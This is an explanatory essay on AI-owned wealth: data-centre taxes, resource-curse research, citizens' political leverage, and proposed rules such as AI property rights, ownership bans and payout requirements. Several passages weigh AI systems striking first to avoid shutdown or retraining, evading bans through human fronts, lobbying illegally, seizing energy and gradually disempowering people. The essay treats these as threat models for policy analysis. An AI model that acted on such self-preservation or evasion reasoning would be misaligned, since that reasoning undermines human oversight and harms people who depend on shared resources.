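A county official told WUSA9 that most of the money has come from a tax on the computers inside the buildings. The rate is $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, close to the 4 per cent in the harvesting model. The county collects the tax without knowing what the computers are for or whether their owner regards them as consumption or investment. The tax would work the same way if an AI system owned the computers, provided the law allowed that.

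Higher rates haven't driven data centres away so far. Neighbouring Prince William County raised its rate on computer equipment from $2.15 to $3.70 in 2024, and data centres kept investing and revenue grew, according to Prince William County (2025). The county later raised the rate to $4.15 and then to $4.50, while cutting the average property owner's bill by $56, according to a county supervisor in the Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*. But a few years is too short to show where companies will build next, and northern Virginia's fibre-optic network gives them an unusual reason to stay.

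Virginia also subsidises its data centres by exempting their equipment from sales tax. The exemption was originally expected to cost about $1.54 million a year, but the state gave up roughly $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*. Opponents point out that this is more than the data centres pay in property tax. The comparison is unfair if it compares the whole state's loss with Loudoun's revenue alone, since other counties collect property tax too. The exemption's net cost also depends on how many data centres would have come without it, which nobody knows. Still, a county can collect a lot of revenue from data centres while the rest of the state helps to pay for them.

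Loudoun now depends on its data centres. Computers lose value quickly, so the county needs a constant supply of new ones to keep its revenue up. One year it collected less than expected because companies upgraded their equipment more slowly, mainly owing to problems with the power grid, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. The county has since set up a reserve, and its proposed budget for 2026 added $47.7 million, about two weeks' worth of the $1.3 billion that data centres pay each year.

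Some residents would rather have fewer data centres. A retired teacher told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop them. She can still vote for county leaders who agree with her, but those leaders would have to replace the tax revenue from data centres or cut services.

### Spending the revenue on people

Loudoun has spent its data-centre money on schools, roads and lower taxes. The split matters a great deal to people who don't own property. The proposed 2026 budget gave affordable housing $17.3 million, the equivalent of one cent on the property tax rate, according to the Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. At that rate, the 34-cent cut in the tax rate since 2016 is worth about $590 million a year. Owners of the most valuable property gain most from the cut, and tenants gain only if it keeps their rents down.

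Wossnig's simulation shows a similar contrast between two taxes that raise nearly the same amount, one on AI revenue and one on licence fees. When the government kept the money from the tax on AI revenue, its wealth tripled relative to output, but household wealth remained almost as unequal as before. When it paid the money from the licence fees to residents, inequality fell more and the government's wealth didn't grow.

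Economists also disagree about how to distribute the revenue. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, everyone receives the same amount whether or not they work. Weinzierl doubts that such payments would be enough to keep a society healthy when most people have no job, and suggests using the revenue to subsidise work that people find meaningful. Korinek and Lockwood reply that tying payments to work is worthwhile only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as social contact or a structure to the day.

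In the harvesting model, all revenue goes to people by assumption. A real government could spend it on weapons, prestige projects or its own officials, and might be more tempted to if it no longer needed its citizens' taxes. If it collected $48 from an AI owner and spent $40 on computing for itself, $8 would be left for people. The AI owner might get most of its tax back by selling the government that computing.

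## How revenue and spending give people political weight

A government that can live on an AI owner's taxes has less need of its citizens' money, and perhaps less reason to spend the revenue on them. Kulveit and colleagues build a general argument on this worry, and so does *The Intelligence Curse*, a long essay about what happens to ordinary people once AI can do their jobs. In steps, the argument they share is:

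1. Governments and companies look after people largely because they need them.
2. They need them as workers, taxpayers and customers.
3. AI systems that work, own capital and spend their returns could take over all three roles.
4. So governments and companies would look after people less.

The size of the loss depends on how strongly "largely" is meant. If governments also look after people for other reasons, such as elections, the conclusion may still be true, but the loss could be small.

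Being needed also doesn't give people political weight by itself. Cotton planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers, who had no rights. Migrants do most of the work in Qatar today and can't vote there. People gain influence when they can withhold something others need and nobody can easily replace them or force them to provide it.

The third step combines AI replacing workers with AI owning wealth, though either could happen without the other. AI that replaces workers takes away their leverage no matter who owns it. If a few billionaires owned all the machines, most people would matter as little to the government as they would under AI owners. AI ownership goes further because it also replaces the billionaires, who would otherwise still pay taxes, invest and shop.

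### Oil money and democracy

Countries whose governments are funded mainly by oil, which political scientists call rentier states, are the closest examples of governments that don't need their citizens' taxes. According to rentier state theory, rulers with oil money can keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax demand less say in how the government spends. Rulers who do need their subjects' money may have to make concessions to get it, which scholars call tax bargaining.

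In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country from 0 to 10 for democracy and compared the score with its oil exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion and the country's previous score. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Kuwait, where fuel exports were 46 per cent of GDP, scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have.

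Taxes explained only part of this. A country scored 0.2 points higher for every additional ten percentage points of revenue that came from taxes on things like income, profits and goods. But allowing for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by just 17 per cent, so most of the effect probably works in other ways, such as through spending on patronage or security forces. Food exports had no such harmful effect. Ross points out that farming employs far more people than oil and brings the state less money, which fits the idea that governments respond to the people they need.

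The main weakness, reported in a footnote, is that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when Ross compared each country only with its own past. Perhaps the oil states would have been undemocratic even without oil, for older reasons.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, examined this doubt using data going back as far as 1800. They followed countries over time and found no link between growing reliance on natural resources and authoritarian rule. Some of their results suggested a benefit. They concluded that resources had helped or made no difference to 45 of the 53 countries that relied on them.

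Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that the answer depends on the period. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies took most of the profit from developing countries' oil. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and the profit began to reach the treasury. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person a year as producers, the rate for non-producers was five times that for producers.

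They also object that Haber and Menaldo judged the 53 countries without comparing them with the rest of the world. Many oil states did become more democratic, but countries without oil did so faster. Nationalisation gives Andersen and Ross an independent reason to expect a change around the date they chose, and they get the same result with any dividing year from 1982 to 1990. This makes it less likely that they picked the date to suit their theory. Their account is more convincing, at least for recent decades.

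A later review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013), cites a pooled analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil harms democracy. It does so mainly by helping dictatorships survive. Researchers disagree about whether it also weakens existing democracies, partly because few democracies have much oil. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that found oil with weighted mixtures of similar countries that didn't. Most of the countries that found oil ended up less democratic than their comparison group, but those that were already highly democratic suffered no harm.

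Wealth seems to protect countries from the antidemocratic effects of oil revenue too. By Ross's 2001 estimates, a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income were $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points if its income were $8,000. If AI revenue had the same effect as oil revenue, it would be more likely to prolong one-party rule in China than to end elections in the United States.

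### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse, and *The Intelligence Curse* accepts it as one. Norway's oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and the country remains among the most democratic in the world. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil.

But oil provides only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, by the essay's figures. Norwegians pay much of the rest and still do most of the country's work. Norway therefore shows that a good government can handle a windfall, but we have not yet seen how a good government acts when it no longer needs its citizens for anything. Guyana, a poorer country, offers some further reassurance. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil hasn't transformed its politics as the theory predicts,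 though its oil boom is only a few years old.

People without a vote depend much more on what their ruler wants or fears. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country had slightly over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

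Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman, for example, took power in 1970 during a rebellion. Rulers can therefore have a selfish reason to build hospitals even if they collect no taxes. *The Intelligence Curse* replies that this reason may not last, because a ruler who buys off the population can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless.

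### How AI owners differ from oil wells

An AI owner that paid no tax would resemble the foreign oil companies before nationalisation. The government would still need its citizens' money, even if they had little to give. An AI owner that paid a lot of tax would free the government from needing that money, as oil revenue does. Taxing AI-held wealth therefore creates a political danger while it solves a financial problem. Kulveit and colleagues raise the same concern about redistribution. Citizens who live on government payments no longer fund the state, and the state gains power over them because it can threaten to stop the payments.

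Unlike an oil well, an AI system that owns wealth might object to a tax or move abroad. A government that depended on taxing it could be less free than an oil state, since it would have to keep its main taxpayer content. Loudoun County already has to think this way about its data centres, although people own them.

### Asking people to pay

The oil studies can't easily separate the effect of taxes from the other differences between countries such as Kuwait and Denmark, but an experiment can. In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, began its first citywide campaign to collect property tax from ordinary residents. For *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Weigel worked with officials to randomly choose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods would get the campaign first. In those neighbourhoods, tax collectors went from door to door,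 wrote an identification number on each house and asked the owner to pay on the spot. In the others, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves, and hardly anyone did.

The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 per cent to 11.6 per cent. Weigel then measured whether residents attended a town hall meeting with officials or submitted a written evaluation of the government. Doing either cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time. The campaign raised participation by about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent, which implies a rise from roughly 16 to 21 per cent. The effect did not appear to fade over the roughly eight months between the collectors' visits and the measurements.

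Residents whom the collectors had registered were more likely to take part, but those who had paid were no more likely to do so than those who hadn't. Weigel thinks the best explanation is bargaining, in which people use the money they haven't yet handed over to demand something in return. One resident complained that erosion threatened the neighbourhood while the government did nothing, and asked, "so why should we pay?" A smaller experiment by Laura Paler in Indonesia, described in Ross's review, had a similar result. People led to think about taxes monitored officials more closely, while people led to think about a windfall didn't.

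Weigel's experiment shows that taxes make people demand more from their government, but the argument about AI depends on the government responding to those demands. A ruler who didn't need the tax money might ignore the town halls rather than repair the roads. The property tax provided less than 5 per cent of the province's revenue even after the campaign, so a government could perhaps keep its citizens politically active with a tax that matters too little to its budget to give them much bargaining power.

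### Strikes and the vote

A strike works because it costs the employer more than giving in would. Suppose a mine makes $10,000 a day and the miners want changes that would cost the owner $1,000 a day. A 30-day strike costs the owner $300,000, as much as the changes would cost over 300 days. If machines can keep 90% of the mine running, the same strike costs only $30,000, and the owner can wait until the miners run out of food. If machines can do all the work, the strike costs the owner nothing.

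Workers have also used strikes against governments. In 1892, barely 2 per cent of Belgians could vote in parliamentary elections, because voting was limited to men who paid enough tax. Protests and strikes the next year led parliament to give all men over 25 a vote, but some men got more than one, according to Canon van Vlaanderen's *Fighting for the Vote*. A strike for equal votes in 1902 failed. Another in 1913 grew by more than 100,000 people in two weeks but won only a parliamentary inquiry, according to Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Belgian socialists general strike for universal suffrage, 1913*. Belgian men gained equal votes after the First World War.

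Finland's general strike of 1905 achieved much more. Within a year, all adults, including women, could vote. But Finland belonged to Russia, whose tsar had just lost a war and faced a revolution at home. Strikes have evidently helped to win the vote, though they worked best against governments that were already in trouble.

Larger studies of how the vote spread mostly examine the threat of revolution rather than strikes, though the two are related. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that this threat was the main reason elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer people the vote. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the idea on European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries as a sign of how worried a government would have been. They found that such events made reform more likely. *Conquered or Granted?*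 (2009), which uses worldwide data, also concludes that the poorer classes won the vote by fighting for it.

A crowd can threaten a government even if nobody in it has a job, depending on whether the police and soldiers will obey an order to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues treat the government's need for their obedience as a separate form of dependence. A government can't mistreat the population too badly when its soldiers have families in that population and can each refuse an order. *The Intelligence Curse* gives a historical example from work by McInnes and colleagues on how technology shapes states. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Power spread more widely with iron, which was common enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men. Autonomous weapons could concentrate power again, whether AI systems or people owned the wealth.

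Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also gives some reason for optimism. They ask why elites who felt threatened didn't just hand out money, and answer that everyone knew the payments could stop once the unrest ended. The vote was a more credible promise because it changed who would make later decisions. If so, people's political weight can outlast the threat that won it. But a vote matters only while officials count it and obey the result, and officials who no longer feared or needed the voters would lose less by cheating.

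The threat of revolution also can't explain every extension of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves accept that other causes played a larger part in women getting the vote.

### The power to withhold investment

Investors can put pressure on a government without organising. The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained how in *Politics and Markets* (1977). A government in a market economy can forbid a company to pollute a river, but it usually can't order the company to build a factory. If companies cancel investments because they dislike a new tax, unemployment rises and voters blame the government. Officials know this, so they consider what business wants without being asked. Lindblom therefore thought that business, even without bribes or lobbyists, held a privileged position in politics that no other group could match.

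David Vogel objected in 1987 that American business had often lost political fights. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Congress passed strict laws on air and water pollution and workplace safety, many of which large companies opposed. Vogel argued that business is strongest when people worry about the economy and weaker when they take growth for granted. Lindblom's mechanism does create pressure, but voters can overcome it.

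AI owners would fit Lindblom's account closely, because they could use this power just by deciding where to build, without needing votes or friends in government. But this power depends partly on jobs. Voters punish a government for losing a car factory because they wanted to work there. If an AI owner's next data centre would employ only 50 people, few voters would mind losing it. The government would still want the tax revenue, and it might fear falling behind a rival country. So as AI investment employs fewer people, its influence over voters should weaken, but its influence over officials may not.

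Ordinary customers can also withhold their money, but doing so takes a lot of organisation. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who made up about three quarters of the city's bus passengers, boycotted the buses for 381 days in 1955 and 1956 in protest at segregated seating. The bus company lost a large part of its income, but the city refused to give in. Segregated seating ended only after the US Supreme Court, which did not depend on passengers' fares, ruled against it.

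### Whose opinions count already

Even with universal suffrage, people and groups with more money may have more influence over policy. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, examines this using 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed changes to US national policy. For each proposal, Gilens and Page estimated support among people with average incomes and among the affluent (those at the 90th income percentile). They also recorded the positions of major interest groups and whether the government adopted the change within four years.

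Gilens and Page found that the government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when only one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four in five did. Once they controlled for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the views of average citizens made almost no difference.

The critics' best point is that rich and middle-income people usually agree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. Omar Bashir showed with simulated data that Gilens and Page's method could make average citizens look powerless even when they weren't, because it is hard to separate the influence of two groups whose views are so similar.

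The 53 per cent figure has its own flaw, since it counts a 51 per cent majority the same as a 90 per cent one. But it is hard to reconcile with the popular reading of the study, that the United States is an oligarchy. It is safer to conclude that affluent people have more influence than others, though the data don't establish how much more.

For AI systems that own wealth, the most important finding may be that average Americans usually want the same policies as the affluent, who usually get what they want. Rich people catch the same diseases as everyone else and also want safe streets. AI owners would share some human interests, such as reliable electricity and courts that enforce contracts, but few of the interests that come from having a body or a family. If AI owners gained the influence that the affluent have now, people would get the policies they want less often.

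### What a government would do for different customers

A government that depended on AI owners for most of its revenue could act quite differently, even if no official wished people harm. The effects would depend on how much AI owners and people want the same things.

Households and AI owners both want plenty of electricity, and a government eager to please AI owners would approve power plants quickly. Their interests conflict when there isn't enough power. A Texas law of 2025 lets the grid operator cut off large new users such as data centres in an emergency, which leaves more power for households. A government that depended on taxes from data centres would be tempted to cut off households first. It would also be tempted to give land to data centres instead of housing, because data centres bring in revenue and new housing adds families who need schools.

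In trade talks, governments have to choose between domestic interests. A country that needs a secure supply of chips might accept longer patents on foreign medicines in exchange, and its patients would pay more for them. Governments make such bargains today, but officials have a reason to limit the harm to patients because patients work and pay taxes.

Government spending on health and schooling could change most. Suppose a government takes 30 per cent of a worker's $50,000 wage in tax. A $100,000 treatment that gives the worker ten more years in the job brings in $150,000, so it pays for itself even if officials care only about money. If AI has pushed the same person's wage down to $5,000, the treatment brings in only $15,000. The calculation for a school is similar. A common objection is that parents will always want human teachers. *The Intelligence Curse* answers that they may well, but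 that the government will have lost its financial reason to pay for them.

Governments already spend a lot on people who won't repay it, which weakens this argument. Social Security and Medicare mainly serve retired people and take up about a third of the US federal budget. A government that treated its citizens purely as an investment would have abolished both. But retired people vote, they have working children who would otherwise have to support them, and many have savings. Younger voters also expect to grow old. Nobody knows whether these programmes would survive if everyone were in a pensioner's position and hardly any voters paid for them.

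Governments have also built schools for reasons other than productivity. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that many European states expanded primary education after internal conflicts in order to teach obedience. A government might keep its schools to teach obedience, but pupils would probably learn less that was useful to them.

### Ballots and campaign money

AI systems can't vote, while people can vote regardless of how much they earn or buy. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on the AI industry's data centres, by CNBC's count, and opposed the data centres in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents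 complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

These results count against a strong form of the dependence argument. Residents refused data centres that some of the world's largest investors wanted to build, even though the projects would have brought tax revenue. Lindblom's mechanism didn't prevent this, perhaps because data centres offer so few jobs.

But the results come from places where people were angry enough to put the question on a ballot. A developer who loses in one town can try the next, and a state government can often overrule its towns. The voters also still had jobs and paid taxes, so local officials had other reasons to listen to them. The November vote therefore can't show whether people could defeat a rich industry after losing their economic weight.

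The AI industry also spends money on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund that favors a single national AI policy over separate state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards on AI.

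People directed all of this spending, and they spent against each other. AI owners might also disagree, and a politician could then play them off against one another. But the sums are small for a large owner. One with $10 billion a year in returns could match Leading the Future's first $100 million with 1 per cent of its income. An AI system might not need to be a legal person to spend this way, since US companies may already spend without limit on independent political campaigns, and an AI system could direct a company's spending.

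Spending money gets politicians' attention more reliably than it wins votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as leaflets and canvassing, in US general elections. Their best estimate of its average persuasive effect was zero. In another experiment, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told some of them that the attendees were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often for attendees described as donors as for those described only as constituents. An AI system that owns wealth could therefore lose every referendum on data centres and still have more influence than voters over the details of a tax law.

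Like votes, courts and constitutions are supposed to protect people regardless of how much tax they pay. Kulveit and colleagues worry that politicians will increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. They don't expect governments to abolish legal protections openly, but citizens could keep every formal right and still find it harder to understand, let alone challenge, what the government did. Whether that would hurt them depends on whose interests the AI systems served. A citizen with a competent AI lawyer might have better access to the law than most people have now.

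### Who would keep control of the state

Even if most people lost their influence, some might keep it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson expects power to concentrate in a few officials, executives and owners of capital. He doesn't see how those people would lose power too, unless AI systems were working against them.

The leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies might compete in ways that endangered them all, but Davidson argues that a few dozen people who deal with each other repeatedly can usually reach an agreement. They could also ask truthful AI advisers where their rivalry was leading. He guesses that if developers solve the technical problem of making AI do what people intend, a future in which all humans lose power is roughly ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. His estimate depends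 on his view that people will go on owning nearly all the capital.

AI-held wealth would weaken that assumption, but AI systems that owned property would still need the state to protect it, so officials would be in a stronger position than workers or customers. That advantage would last only while people, or AI systems that obeyed them, ran the police and the courts. Officials would have little power left if they handed that work to systems that favoured the AI owners.

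If citizens lost their economic weight, it would still matter to them whether a few people or no people remained in charge. People in power have families and reputations, they fall ill, and some of them care about strangers, so they may have reasons to support public welfare. But rulers differ in how much they provide. The Sultan of Oman built hospitals and the president of Equatorial Guinea largely didn't, though their countries had similar resource income per person. Citizens without economic weight would depend on which kind of ruler they happened to have.

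Davidson also expects people to see the problem coming, because it would develop gradually, and to respond better later than they could now. People would certainly know more by then, but they would also have less to bargain with if strikes, taxes and investment are part of what makes governments listen. Belgian workers, for example, won the vote when the mines still depended on their labor.

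## Rules that could tie AI-held wealth to human welfare

While governments still need human work and taxes, people could write rules for AI-held wealth. They would first have to decide whether AI systems may own anything. Anyone worried about AI owners might want to forbid AI ownership, but some researchers argue that people would be safer if AI systems had property.

### The case for letting AI systems own property

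Salib and Goldstein (2026) begin *AI Rights for Human Safety* by arguing that an AI system whose goals differ from its owner's has a reason to attack first, because it can expect the owner to shut it down or retrain it. People then have a reason to attack before it does. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

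Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Courts could then enforce small bargains between humans and AI systems, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. They couldn't enforce a peace treaty, because no court would survive a successful attack, but continuing trade would give both sides a reason not to attack. If a surprise attack earns 5,000 but ends all trade, and each trade earns each side 3, both sides earn more by trading once they have made 1,667 trades.

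This leaves out how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed, but more trades aren't always enough. If each trade is worth 1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 300. For a side that discounts the future by 4 per cent a year, trade beats attack only if there are at least about 67 trades a year. Peace also requires trust, since a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein accept this and hope that legal rights would signal people's intention to trade.

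Peace between people and AI systems could still leave people with very little. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and leaves the rest to the winner. If the two sides are equally likely to win, each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more than that. But if the AI systems had a 90 per cent chance of winning, they could expect 72 per cent from a war and people only 8 per cent. Both sides would then prefer a peace that left people with 10 per cent.

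In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post from December 2024, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI system that wanted only paper clips would have less reason to deceive anyone if it had property and could buy them openly. He also argues that new owners who obey the same laws as everyone else usually raise living standards, because a larger population brings more inventions and trade. Humans' share of wealth would fall, but they could be richer than before. Barnett compares humans to the aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, who lost influence as a class but did not necessarily live any worse.

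Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a shorter essay that accompanies Salib and Goldstein's work, presents this as a choice between growth and distribution. Forced workers have little reason to work hard or invent things, and one study it cites found that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's GDP by nearly 18 per cent. If AI systems took half of all resources but the economy became more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been, people would be better off. If AI rights raised annual growth from 3 to 5 per cent, people would break even after about 36 years if the AI share stayed at 50 per cent, or after about 120 years if it stayed at 90 per cent.

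The comparison with serfs is doubtful because lords didn't choose what serfs wanted, while developers partly choose what AI systems want. A system that wanted to do its job well wouldn't need wages to work hard. According to the essay, however, developers can't yet control those wants reliably. The essay also proposes taxing large fortunes whether people or AI systems hold them, so the benefit to people depends partly on a tax that wealthy AI systems would have reason to resist.

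### What people would have to offer

Salib and Goldstein's argument fails if AI systems gain nothing from trading with people. People could sell land and minerals, but only until the AI systems had bought them. After that, trade would continue only if AI systems wanted human work.

Comparative advantage could give AI systems a reason to hire people, depending on what the systems are short of. Suppose an AI system that searches for prime numbers is short of chips. A person can look after its servers without using any of those chips, so hiring the person frees computing time for the search. If the system is short of energy instead, it does better to look after the servers itself, because people need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein concede that such a system would have a strong reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that more capable AI systems would end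 the shortage, for example by building fusion reactors, but data centres and households already compete for electricity.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi proposes letting AI systems earn wages and hold stocks, land and bonds as people do. In *The case for AI property rights*, he says he thinks property could protect people even if their work became worthless. He compares this to Alaska, whose property he values at about $1 trillion without federal holdings. The other 49 US states could easily win a war against Alaska and seize that property. He thinks they don't do so mainly because a seizure would make everyone else fear being next, and people would stop working and investing. He argues that AI systems that owned property would have the same reason not to seize human property.

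Assadi admits that this protection would fail if one AI system became powerful enough to ignore the others, or if AI systems coordinated so well that they no longer needed property law to keep the peace. AI systems might also agree to respect only each other's property. He thinks denying them rights would make such an agreement more likely by giving them a shared grievance against people.

Even perfectly secure property rights protect only what people already own. They do nothing for people who have no wealth, and they don't stop AI systems from legally outbidding people for land.

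### The case against

AI systems that own wealth could grow it faster than people do if they reinvested more, and they could spend part of it on lobbying. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a possible outcome in which AI systems at first respect human property and build up their own capital. The economy grows faster, but AI systems capture a growing share of the gains, until the human share approaches zero. Inequality among people may even fall. If people and AI systems then came into conflict over energy, land or minerals, the AI systems might stop respecting human property.

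Salib and Goldstein would try to prevent this by attaching duties to the rights. AI owners could not buy weapons or political influence, improve their own abilities without human oversight, or copy themselves freely. Courts could fine AI owners for breaking these rules because they would have property to lose. The fines might have to be very large, though. If illegal lobbying would bring an AI owner $1 billion and it had a 40 per cent chance of getting caught and losing that gain, only a fine of more than $1.5 billion would deter it, and an owner with less money than that could not pay the fine.

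A critic of Barnett's post objected that an AI system will look for ways around a limit wherever people draw it, and that if police can stop AI owners from stockpiling weapons, they should also be able to stop AI systems from owning property. Barnett replied that most AI systems could get much of what they wanted by trading lawfully, so fewer would want to break the remaining rules. That is plausible for systems with modest aims, but a system that owns more can also spend more on breaking those rules.

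Both sides rely on law enforcement. Supporters of AI property rights assume that courts could control wealthy AI systems and that people would still have useful work or secure property. Opponents expect that people will eventually not have anything to offer in exchange, and their position requires a state strong enough to keep AI systems from acquiring any wealth.

### A ban, or a human beneficiary

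For any rule, it helps to ask which channel it repairs, who would have to enforce it and how somebody could evade it.

A ban on AI ownership, which some US states have come close to passing, would keep investors human. People would receive the returns on capital and could spend them, and governments could tax those returns as they do now. A ban wouldn't restore wages lost to automation. Courts would enforce it mainly by refusing to recognise an AI system's claims, and banks and land registries would have to check who their customers were.

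An AI system might get around the ban by paying a person to pose as the owner. But the person could keep everything, and a court would side with them. If $1 million of shares earned $80,000 a year, the AI system would have to pay the person about $80,000 a year to make staying loyal as profitable as keeping the shares, which would leave it with almost nothing. The arrangement works better if the AI system has other leverage over the person, such as the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet. Paper ownership is an easier way around the ban, because people do own the company and nobody breaks the law.

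A government could require a human beneficiary for everything an AI system earns, instead of banning AI ownership. Syed, Akarma and colleagues propose something similar for taxes in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026). Every AI agent or robot above a certain size would have a record of its owner, tasks and energy use. The business that benefits would pay the tax, and the machine would get no rights. This would protect tax revenue as long as tax officials can find the machines and trace the profit.

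A rule that gives human beneficiaries a right to AI-held wealth doesn't guarantee that they receive any of it. An AI manager could reinvest all the profit, like a company that never pays a dividend. And if the only beneficiary is a billionaire, the rule would do little for anyone else.

### A minimum payout

A government could prevent endless reinvestment by requiring a payout. US private foundations generally have to spend about 5 per cent of their investment assets each year on charitable purposes. If AI systems had to pay the same share of their investment assets to people, households would have more to spend, and some of their spending would become other people's wages.

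The effect of a payout rule depends on the return AI owners earn. If they earn 8 per cent and pay out 5 per cent, their wealth grows by 3 per cent a year, which an ordinary economy could match. If they earn 25 per cent, their wealth would still grow by 20 per cent a year. People would then receive more money every year, but their share of the economy would shrink.

The tax office would have to value the assets and check where the money went. Foundations can count reasonable administrative costs towards the 5 per cent. They can also give to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no general deadline for passing the money on. An AI owner could use similar loopholes. It might pay people in credits for its own computing service, with a face value of $50 million, that cost the owner only $5 million to provide. A rule that required equal cash payments to everyone would prevent this,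 but the owner could still undervalue its assets.

### Land and power reserved for people

A payout helps people less if AI systems can outbid them for the things they want to buy. In Korinek's model of people and machines, people can avoid being outbid if machines don't use the land and other resources in fixed supply that go into making goods for people. A government could try to bring this about by reserving some of those resources for people.

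In the earlier example of a valley with 100,000 acres, people spend $100 million a year on land and AI owners spend $200 million. Without a rule, everyone pays $3,000 an acre and people get a third of the land. If the government reserves 60,000 acres for people, their rent falls to about $1,670 an acre, while AI owners pay $5,000 an acre for the rest.

The rule works through prices and helps even people who own nothing. But anyone who rents a reserved acre for $1,670 could secretly sublet it to an AI owner for three times as much. Inspectors would have to check that farms were growing food, and officials would face constant pressure to rezone the land. Electricity would be easier to monitor because it passes through meters. AI owners would press hardest for access to the reserve when they were short of energy, which is also when people would need it most.

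A cap on machines would reduce the competition directly. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which countries limit the production of robots and computing hardware. Companies would bid for permits, and everyone would receive a "Citizen's Dividend" from the proceeds. Growiec and colleagues think this would be harder to evade than a tax on capital, because companies would have to buy permits before building the machines. But countries outside the agreement could attract machines that its members didn't allow.

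### Shares for everyone

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, a newsletter published by the research group Epoch AI, rank ways of sharing wealth by how much control they give people over capital. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that could do people's jobs.)

| Policy | What people get |
| --- | --- |
| Philanthropy | Whatever the owners choose to give |
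| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Returns on capital that the state owns for them |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and a device to stop some of the machines |

A basic income paid from taxes would support household spending, but tax officials would have to collect the tax every year from owners who could move abroad or hide their profits. Growiec and colleagues also expect owners to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than the economy, which would weaken the basic income without abolishing it. If the payments began at 15 per cent of output and stayed fixed while the economy grew by 10 per cent a year, they would fall to about 2 per cent of output after 20 years.

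Shares gain value as the companies grow, and they pay dividends wherever those companies move. Shareholders can also vote on what a company does. If machines did all the essential work, nearly all income would come from physical capital. Growiec and colleagues find that only policies aimed at that capital or its returns would then reduce inequality. A tax on AI software would eventually raise little, because software would be plentiful while the machines needed to run it would be scarce.

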